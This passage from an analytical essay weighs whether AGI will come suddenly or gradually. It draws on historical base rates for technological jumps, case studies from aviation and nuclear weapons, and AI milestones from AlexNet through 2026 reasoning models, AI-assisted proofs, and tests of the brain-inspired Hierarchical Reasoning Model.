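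Several of these jumps had little practical benefit at first. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a long document sooner. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building.

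Jumps were concentrated in the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, costs included, had none, though Grace warns that their data were poor enough that some could have been missed. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. This favours the gradualists, because people disagree about how suddenly AGI will become useful or powerful, and a jump in one feature of an AI system needn't make it either.

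### The base rate

The counts imply several base rates for large, robust jumps, depending on what one divides by:

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 12 of 38, or 32% |
| Average chance in a given trend in a given year | 0.1% |
| Average share of new data points that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Average share of a trend's total progress that came from such jumps | 14% |

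At 0.1% a year, a trend has about a 2.5% chance of a large jump within 25 years. But the last row fits the question better, because AGI is a level of ability that researchers might reach at any date. If we pick a level at random on one of these trends, the chance that progress passed it during a large jump is about one in seven.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for trends that jumped. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had made a big jump.

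Sempere relied on quick reading rather than measurement, so some of the twelve would fail a closer check. About a third of AI Impacts' candidates passed its test. If the same share of Sempere's twelve passed, four would remain, giving a base rate of 8%. One of the project's researchers replied that eight technologies appeared on both lists and three of them had passed, which would put the base rate at 9%. The researcher also pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, contain many separate technologies, any of which might have jumped, so the rate for a single technology should be lower.

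Other biases lead to an undercount of jumps. AI Impacts followed some trends for only short periods, and a jump in a poorly documented century can hardly ever count as robust. Sempere thinks this filter is too strict, since it leaves out the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press. For AI, Sempere raises the estimate from about 10% to 30%, but says the adjustment doesn't follow any principled method.

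A hundred years is also a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one commenter imagined a secret government project that spends $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects spend about $100 million. Given how fast AI computation was growing at the time, this 10,000-fold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. The breakthrough that Byrnes predicts could likewise transform the world without meeting the hundred-year threshold. With a threshold of ten years, the base rate is 42%, since 16 of the 38 trends had a robust jump of at least that size.

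Another commenter thought the exercise missed the point because historians can, with enough hindsight, find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter argued that what matters is whether a change looks sudden to the people who have to respond to it, as European ships did to the Aztecs. This is a good reason not to use the base rate to predict how much warning governments will get. It is a weaker objection if the question is whether the builders had working prototypes, since Europeans had certainly sailed earlier versions of those ships.

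### Technologies with no predecessor

AI Impacts scores a new record only if there are at least two earlier ones, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with. This rules out measures that start from zero, so the first machine of a new kind can enter the data only if it can be measured against something older. For example, AI Impacts compared the telegraph cable with ships, and the atomic bomb with TNT.

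A brain-modelled AGI with no working predecessors would also show up in the cost of intellectual work, which people and LLMs already do, so a count that leaves out measures starting from zero could still include it. Leaving out those measures does mean that the count can't show how good the first examples of new technologies usually are. AI Impacts knows of no tendency for technologies that became very important to begin with unusually large jumps, but it hasn't searched for one specifically.

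A jump in a trend also doesn't mean that the builders skipped the prototypes. Aeroplanes had been flying for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903, at about 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest liners if it could have flown that far. It couldn't, so aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the Atlantic speed record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all those years of progress at once.

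Missiles crossed a similar threshold. An unpowered projectile has to start at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first missile that could do it had to be faster than every aeroplane. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Byrnes's scenario may work the same way, with a method that improves for years while still worse than LLMs and enters the public record only when it passes them.

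Most of the other events in the table also had working predecessors. Engineers had sent telegrams over land before they tried to send them across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge were extreme versions of existing ships, guns and bridges. The record superconductor came a year after a related material that worked at about 30 kelvin, a third of the new record. Physicists had thought superconduction impossible above roughly 30 kelvin, and within two years of the first discovery they had reached about 125 kelvin. The superconductors are the closest match in the table to Byrnes's prediction that a new kind of method will start near the old record and then far exceed it, but the jump was in a laboratory measurement rather than in what people could do with superconductors.

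Only nuclear weapons clearly combined a new principle with a first version that was already overwhelming. That is one trend in 38, or 2.6%, about half the 5% that Rohin Shah assumed when he argued with Rob Bensinger about first versions. But with a single case, we can't distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 10%, so looking at how particular inventions came about is more useful.

### Kites, gliders and the first aeroplane

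Wilbur and Orville Wright built a long series of prototypes, described in *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina*, a US National Park Service handbook. In 1899 they flew a kite with a five-foot wingspan to test their idea of steering by twisting the wings. In 1900 they built a glider for $15 that could carry a person, and in 1901 they built a larger one.

The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated from existing data, according to NASA. Wilbur was so discouraged that he told Orville people would not fly within a thousand years, but the brothers made their first powered flight about two years later.

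The brothers then built a wind tunnel from a six-foot wooden box and tested more than 200 model wings in about two months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that the tables they had blamed, by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, were largely correct. The main error was in a figure for air pressure that engineers had used since the 18th century. With better numbers, they built the 1902 glider, made nearly 1,000 flights in it and set an American distance record of 622½ feet.

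By the time the Wright brothers added an engine, they could trust their calculations. They had neither the time nor the money to develop a propeller by trial and error, so they worked out a theory of propellers and used it to design one. Its thrust was within 1% of their prediction. The first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, less than a fifth of their glider's record. The best flight that day covered 852 feet.

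The Wrights skipped a stage with the propeller, but not with the aeroplane as a whole, which they developed through a series of working gliders. Sempere still reasonably counts their work as a big discontinuity, because they progressed so much faster than anyone before them. With a better method, their small team overtook the field in four and a half years of spare time. They didn't need buyers for the gliders because they paid for them out of their bicycle business. A method modelled on the brain could develop in the same way, through many prototypes and without customers.

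The handbook also describes a failed attempt to go straight from a small demonstration to a full-sized machine. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew powered models but failed with an aircraft big enough to carry a person. Doubling a model's length takes about eight times the power. Many proposals for brain-like AI exist only as toy models, and nobody knows what doubling their size would require.

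### Steam engines

The steam engine shows how bad a useful prototype can be. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 wasted more than 99% of the energy in its coal. It spread anyway, mainly because it pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing and the alternative was a team of horses. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the fuel economy of Newcomen's design. Engines with James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, used less than half as much fuel as Smeaton's. Engines that could drive factory machinery became common only from the 1780s, about seventy years after Newcomen's first.

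Newcomen's engine could improve gradually, without having to cross a threshold, because a slightly better engine pumped slightly more water for each ton of coal. It also had weak competitors. If every mine had already had an electric pump, nobody would have bought Newcomen's engine, and only enthusiasts would have worked on improving it. A poor system modelled on the brain would face similar competition from LLMs, except perhaps in robotics.

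### The reactor and the two bombs

A nuclear chain reaction does have a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's example of the almost-critical reactor. A pile of uranium just short of that threshold produces no useful power.

Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago crossed this threshold on 2 December 1942. They had already built a series of smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. These piles had no commercial use, but the team learned a great deal from them by measuring how many neutrons each arrangement lost. As they stacked the final pile layer by layer, they used neutron counts to judge how close they were, so Fermi knew in advance roughly which layer would be enough.

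The first reactor was also feeble, initially running at half a watt, less than a torch bulb uses. The project's first large production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up less than two years later with a design power of 250 megawatts, 500 million times as much. Within hours it began to shut down because one of the products of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The designers had not foreseen this effect, which appeared only at high power, even though theory had correctly predicted the threshold for a chain reaction. They could overcome it only because cautious engineers had left room for extra fuel.

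The same project produced two bomb designs but tested only one of them in full before using it. The other, a gun-type weapon, fired one piece of uranium into another. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima without ever having set off a complete one, because its physics was simple and the team had tested the gun and measured the uranium's properties well enough. There was also too little enriched uranium to spare for a test.

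The plutonium bomb had to squeeze its core evenly from all sides with explosives. Small irregularities could ruin the effect, and the scientists could not calculate them with confidence, so they exploded a complete device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima. Under the same time pressure, they skipped a full test of the uranium bomb because they could predict how that design would behave.

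Grace lists several features that might explain why nuclear weapons jumped. They drew on a new source of energy, they depended on a critical mass, and by the time physicists understood that they were possible, it was already worth spending enormous sums on them. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. Nuclear weapons are the best historical support for the fast route, but they took far more work than the 0 to 30 person-years that Byrnes expects for the final stretch to superintelligence, and the project's secrecy made their arrival look more sudden from outside than it was.

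### The Saturn V

Rocket engineers had traditionally tested a new rocket one stage at a time, with dummy weights in place of the upper stages. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed spaceflight programme, decided that the Saturn V moon rocket would fly with all three stages live on its first launch. Wernher von Braun's engineers were sceptical, but the flight, on 9 November 1967, succeeded. The third Saturn V to fly carried astronauts around the Moon.

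Engineers had already fired each stage on the ground and flown a version of the third stage on a smaller rocket, and the team had years of practice from the earlier Saturn I. Even so, the second flight had violent vibrations and lost two engines. The Soviet N1 moon rocket also flew complete from the start, but its builders had no stand for firing the whole 30-engine first stage. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The contrast suggests that ground tests, more than Mueller's boldness, let NASA skip a phase of flight testing.

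### Simple ideas found late

Byrnes needs a slightly different kind of historical example, a simple idea that people could have had much earlier and that changed a great deal as soon as it arrived. In *Foom & Doom 1* he mentions wheeled suitcases, torpedo bats and Bitcoin. AI Impacts' published case studies don't include these inventions, but the inventions' histories give a fair idea of how they would score.

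The wheeled suitcase came late and caught on slowly, and even this simple idea had a poor prototype for 15 years. Bernard Sadow patented a version in 1972 that people pulled by a strap, and it tended to wobble. The upright version with a long handle followed in 1987. The torpedo bat caused a sensation in the first week of the 2025 baseball season, but home runs across the league rose only slightly that year.

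Bitcoin is a better example, because it solved a problem that had defeated earlier designers of digital money. But it started very small. In 2010, more than a year after its launch, somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and Bitcoin took about four years to reach a total market value of $1 billion. It was also slower than ordinary card payments. Its new feature was digital payment without a trusted institution, which started from roughly zero, so AI Impacts would have had no earlier trend to compare it with.

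Byrnes's remaining example, the nuclear chain reaction, did lead to a large jump, but he says only that people could arguably have had the idea earlier. It had to wait for advances in nuclear physics. He answers that AI may also be waiting for a missing piece of theory. This is plausible, but people exploited the chain reaction almost as soon as the physics allowed, so it doesn't show that a long-overlooked idea can produce a large jump. None of his other three examples made a large jump in anything important when it first appeared.

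### What let builders skip a stage

Builders who skipped a step could usually predict how the finished thing would behave. The Wrights had their propeller theory, and the designers of the gun-type bomb had measured what they needed to know. The designer of the George Washington Bridge relied on a new, still unconfirmed theory that long bridges could be much less stiff, and made the deck far thinner for its length than was usual. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose design extended the same theory, shook itself apart in a moderate wind because the theory didn't account for how a light deck responds to moving air.

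AI has a partial equivalent in scaling laws, which let developers forecast how well a larger LLM will predict text. These laws apply to a design that already exists, and they don't predict which new abilities will come with the improvement. A method based on the cortex has nothing comparable, and even a correct theory of how the cortex learns might not predict how capable a machine based on that theory would be. Until somebody can make such predictions, builders of brain-modelled AI are closer to the implosion team, who had to test the whole device to find out whether it would work.

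Tested components are easier to find. A new kind of AI could use existing chips, data centres and training software, much as the Saturn V used engines that had already run on the ground. But Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm itself is missing, and researchers have no agreed way to test an incomplete one on its own. The brain shows that a complete one can work, but birds had likewise shown that flight was possible, and the Wrights still had to measure the lift of their own wings.

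Nobody knows whether intelligence has a threshold like a reactor's. If it does, then by analogy the first system past it could be very weak and its successors very powerful soon afterwards. Fermi could see the reactor's threshold coming because he could track the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the last. AI researchers have no such measure for a brain-like learner. If they found one, the people with access to it might see AGI approaching through a series of systems that looked worthless to everyone else.

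## What the record of AI progress shows

Past AI breakthroughs are a closer guide to AGI than ships or bridges. The four that come up most often in arguments about speed are the image-recognition program AlexNet, the game-playing program AlphaZero, the transformer, and the training of LLMs to reason step by step. For each, we can check what existed just before, how big the gain was and how soon people were using it.

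### AlexNet

From 2010, researchers competed every year to label photographs from ImageNet, a huge collection of sorted pictures. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won in 2012 by a wide margin:

| Year | Winner's error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 15.3% |
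| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the year before, so AlexNet's gain of 10.5 points equalled about 4.4 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year that had passed puts AlexNet 3.4 years ahead of the trend. Two earlier results are weak evidence of a trend, but AI Impacts also examined AlexNet and found no jump of ten years or more. Progress also sped up after 2012, with the error rate falling by nearly four points a year.

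Networks similar to AlexNet were already reading handwritten cheques for American banks in the 1990s, and in 2011 one built by a Swiss team recognised traffic signs more accurately than people did. The Toronto team made AlexNet much bigger, with 60 million parameters, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs using two gaming chips for five or six days. Most entrants in the 2013 contest used networks of the same kind, and Google had put one into its photo search by the middle of that year. But anyone who followed only the ImageNet results would have had no warning of AlexNet, because no such network was among the leaders in 2011.

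### AlphaZero

Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. It started with the rules of chess and random moves, studied no human games, and learned by playing against itself. After four hours it was better than Stockfish, a leading chess program that was already far stronger than any person. It passed the best program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in about two hours. In Go it needed about 30 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

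Steven Byrnes cites AlphaZero as a case where reaching the level of a skilled human was most of the work. This holds within the chess training run, where the program's rating rose steeply through the whole human range and levelled off only well above it.

The research before that run took longer and produced a series of strong programs. AlphaGo, which learned first from human games, beat a professional in October 2015. A later version had won 60 online games in a row against top players by January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, followed in October 2017. The paper on the first AlphaGo had 20 authors. If all of them had worked full-time for the 15 months between the first professional win and the 60 straight victories, they would have spent 25 person-years. That is within Byrnes's range of 0 to 30 person-years, so his estimate looks about right for Go.

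But board games are an unusually easy case, because the rules never change, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Nobody can practise running a business on that scale. Byrnes expects his brain-like method to learn from far less experience, as people do, but AlphaZero does not use such a method. Its results support the claim that nothing special happens at the human level when practice is fast and plentiful, but they don't show what happens when each attempt takes months.

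AlphaZero's methods spread quickly among chess programmers. Volunteers built an open-source version in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. AlphaZero had little commercial use outside games.

### The transformer

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a way to translate between languages. The leading systems at the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Since 2014, researchers had been giving these networks "attention", a mechanism that lets a program look back at the words that matter most. Google Translate already used such a system. The transformer kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading, so it could process all the words of a text in parallel, which suits modern chips.

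*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, raised the best score on a standard English-to-German translation test from 26.4 to 28.4 on a 100-point scale. That was a good result for a single paper, but little indication that ChatGPT would follow. The transformer's advantage grew as people made it bigger. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes cites a 2020 study that plotted how well transformers and LSTMs, the older recurrent design, predict text as they gain parameters. He takes the difference between their curves as a precedent for a new paradigm that gets far more out of each unit of computation.

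The transformer is a fair precedent for the size of the advantage a breakthrough could bring, but its advantage took years to arrive. Google's search engine used a transformer by late 2019, and ChatGPT appeared almost five and a half years after the original paper. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out between the paper and ChatGPT, and each was a working system that was visibly better than the last.

### Step-by-step reasoning

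In January 2022, Google researchers reported that LLMs solve more problems when the prompt includes a few worked examples with intermediate steps. This raised one large Google model's score on school arithmetic problems from 18% to 57% without retraining. Small models gained little or nothing.

The larger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by trial and error, rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. On a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Within four months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability.

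*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a broader comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. These figures match the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), an ongoing discussion thread, notes that the rate of increase roughly doubled around then. At the earlier rate of about 7 points a year, a 22-point gain would have taken about three years. The two models came out 11 months apart, so o3 was about two years ahead of the old trend, with o1 as an intermediate step.

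As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. This looks like one training method reaching Anthropic later than OpenAI. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. The fourth is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't targeted.

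On the most familiar measure of AI progress, the trend steepened. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. That length had been doubling every 7 months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. For models from 2024 onwards, it doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

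### Many small ideas or a few large ones

Gradualists expect progress to come from many small improvements. One test is to measure how much less computation developers need each year to get the same result, and to find out why. Suppose a training run takes 1,000 chips for a month. If the computation needed halves every eight months, the same result takes 500 chips for a month eight months later, 125 after two years and about 16 after four.

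In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. Their 90% interval was wide, from 2 to 22 months, so the computation needed might have fallen 64-fold each year or only 1.5-fold.

The earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain over those 11 years. To find which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed important innovations of the period from small models, retrained the models and measured the loss. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which gives a larger gain in bigger models.

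Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's savings can grow with scale. A design might save only 10% at one size and be four times as efficient in a training run 100,000 times as large. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, is a real example. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Llama model from Meta took 30.8 million on faster chips. Epoch AI found that the innovations that helped most work best at scale.

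In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that this makes the eight-month figure mostly an artefact. In a simplified case, everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of the models. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times greater at 2025 sizes than at 2018 sizes, the usual method will record another tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody has had a new idea. Among later ideas, Byrnes credits "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, with a gain of up to threefold. He credits five smaller changes with less than 1.5-fold combined, and everything Gundlach and colleagues left out with perhaps twofold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about ninefold.

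Better training data may have contributed more to AI progress than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published recipes and public data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered, because much of it went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

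*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) gives a far higher estimate. It looks at the models that got the most from their training computation and includes the training that follows text prediction.

| Work | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Innovations tested in small models, 2012–2023 | under 1.25 times |
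| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.9 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Published results, 2012–2023 | about 2.8 times |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

These figures measure different things, so they can't settle how fast "algorithms" improve. But the studies of where the gains came from weaken the claim that progress came from countless small inventions, and Byrnes has the stronger case on that point. Even so, a large idea doesn't have to produce a large jump. One design made an enormous difference, but its benefits arrived gradually because people needed years to build the chips and data centres to exploit it.

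The next breakthrough might skip the prototype stage, since the data centres now exist. A small laboratory could also overlook a method that pays off only at scale, because it would look ordinary on a few chips. This makes a sudden jump more plausible inside a big company than in a small group. Byrnes expects a method that works well with little computation, which has no precedent in the history of LLMs.

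### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a measure that AI companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, records how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. At each point in the text the model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the loss is lower when the token that actually follows had a high probability. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The probabilities assume natural logarithms, which are usual in this field:

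| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Progress can be smooth when measured by perplexity and still produce abilities that surprise everyone. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot that often failed at school mathematics and a system that solves famous open problems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

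Progress on this measure hasn't been smooth recently either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on part of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

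AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old one. By November, OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, after several models rather than a single advance. If the new rate continued, the lead would reach ten years in the autumn of 2027.

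Part of this may be OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz notes that the company's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved mainly through reasoning and other later training. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. This is plausible because the earlier trend was unusually flat. Loss had fallen by 0.08 in roughly a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about half the 2026 rate. The curve's shape may also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

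Loss also leaves out the later training by trial and error, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out when he published the company's curve in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That omission is large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that the ECI scores of openly released reasoning models with the same loss still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models.

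The ECI itself shows a smaller acceleration. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that 5-point gain equals about four months of progress. Epoch AI's table gives 158.6 for the best model of early March. Extending the trend from that score gives about 168 by November, so the record was about five months ahead of the trend. This comparison is rough, since Epoch AI may revise its scores as it adds tests.

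METR has suggested why the loss broke its trend while the broader indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Its hypothesis is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that is better at prediction needn't be correspondingly better at solving problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure, which will make the size of future jumps harder to estimate.

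AI progress in 2026 so far is best described as a much steeper trend within the old paradigm. Reasoning training was a new method, but developers applied it to LLMs, and the recent fall in loss comes from the same text prediction that produced GPT-3. Each step produced a working system. This supports the gradualists' view, since the prototypes arrived in order, but it is also uncomfortable for them because people had only months to study each one.

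### Proofs of famous problems

The pace of AI progress has been most visible in mathematics. In early 2022, it was news that AI could solve 57% of school arithmetic problems. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Hundreds more results followed in October, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

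The proof of the Riemann hypothesis even had something like a prototype. The hypothesis says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that each zero lies less than 1/2 away from that line. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already cut the maximum distance to 3/8 before the full proof reduced it to zero. Few people concluded from the earlier result that a full proof was near. At dinner the evening before the announcement, somebody asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away.

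Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Hardly anyone can read the proof, which would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary notation, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding and that this one doesn't. Their objection matters for mathematics as a discipline, but it doesn't make the machine's answer any less correct.

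This bears on Byrnes's comparison between the core of intelligence and the Riemann hypothesis. He doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof of the hypothesis. An LLM has now helped to find one, though it is far from simple. An elegant proof may still exist, as may a simple core of intelligence. But people proved the hypothesis without finding an elegant proof, using the combination of computing power and hard work that Byrnes considers an absurdly roundabout way to build AGI.

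Mathematics also flatters AI, because the feedback is free and reliable, as in chess, and few other kinds of work offer that.

### How Byrnes's predictions have fared

In June 2025, Byrnes predicted that LLMs would help researchers find the next paradigm only in the way that other tools do, such as Google, the research archive arXiv and the programming library PyTorch. The prediction already looks wrong as a description of research in general. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the proof but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is a kind of help that PyTorch does not give.

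Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers there get done. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also estimates the speed-up from AI labour at about twofold. Ordinary tools have sped up research too, so a doubling alone wouldn't prove Byrnes wrong. His narrower claim, about finding a successor to LLMs, remains untested because nobody has found one.

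He also predicted that LLMs would never carry out very large projects alone. No LLM is known to have passed his test of building a billion-dollar-a-year company unaided. He compared existing AI to people who could do pieces of such a project only if angels kept stepping in to assign tasks and keep the work on course. Alpöge played that role in the Riemann proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, thinks current AI could not have produced the proof on its own and stresses that Alpöge steered the work for months.

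OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is a harder case for Byrnes. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If all of them worked throughout, the project was very large, at 880,000 hours of labour, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. But people chose the problem, and Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

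Byrnes has since dropped the idea that LLMs would reach a plateau. He now expects them to keep improving in some respects, but not to be able to spend years building new concepts on top of other new concepts, because they can't store what they learn in their weights. The Riemann proof is partial evidence against this, since it stacks millions of new steps on top of each other. But those steps are stored in a library outside the model, where a proof-checker guarantees that each one is sound. A business has no such checker, so having LLMs run a company for several years, without anyone pointing out their mistakes, would be a much better test of his claim.

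## Tests of systems modelled on the brain or on human thought

Several groups have built AI systems based on ideas about how brains work. Some of these systems do remarkably well for their size on a narrow range of tasks, but none has nearly the breadth of a leading LLM. When other researchers have analysed one of these systems to see why it works, the feature borrowed from the brain has usually explained only a small part of its success.

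### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-tested example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. Its founders developed it in a brain-research laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Fortune (2025), they believe it can surpass transformers entirely.

Different parts of the brain work at different speeds, and HRM imitates this with two small networks. The fast network works on the details of a puzzle for a few steps. The slow network then revises the overall plan, and the fast one starts again from there. After two rounds, the model produces a complete answer and a score for whether to stop. If it doesn't stop, it repeats the process from where it left off, up to 16 times.

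Sapient tested HRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle shows two or three coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 41% of the public puzzles in the first version of the test, with two attempts at each. It has 27 million parameters, less than a 6,000th of GPT-3's total, and was not trained on any text.

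ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then did its own tests, described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of the non-public puzzles in the first version of the benchmark and 2% of those in the harder second version. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model.

ARC Prize also ran an ablation, removing or replacing parts of HRM to see which matter. When it replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's, although nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. The outer loop, in which the model goes back over its own answer, mattered far more. Allowing a second pass in training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes doubled it.

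HRM's learning was also narrower than the headline result suggests. Its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31%. Most of its success therefore came from fitting the network to those specific puzzles. HRM identified each puzzle by a code number and couldn't attempt one whose number was missing from its training data.

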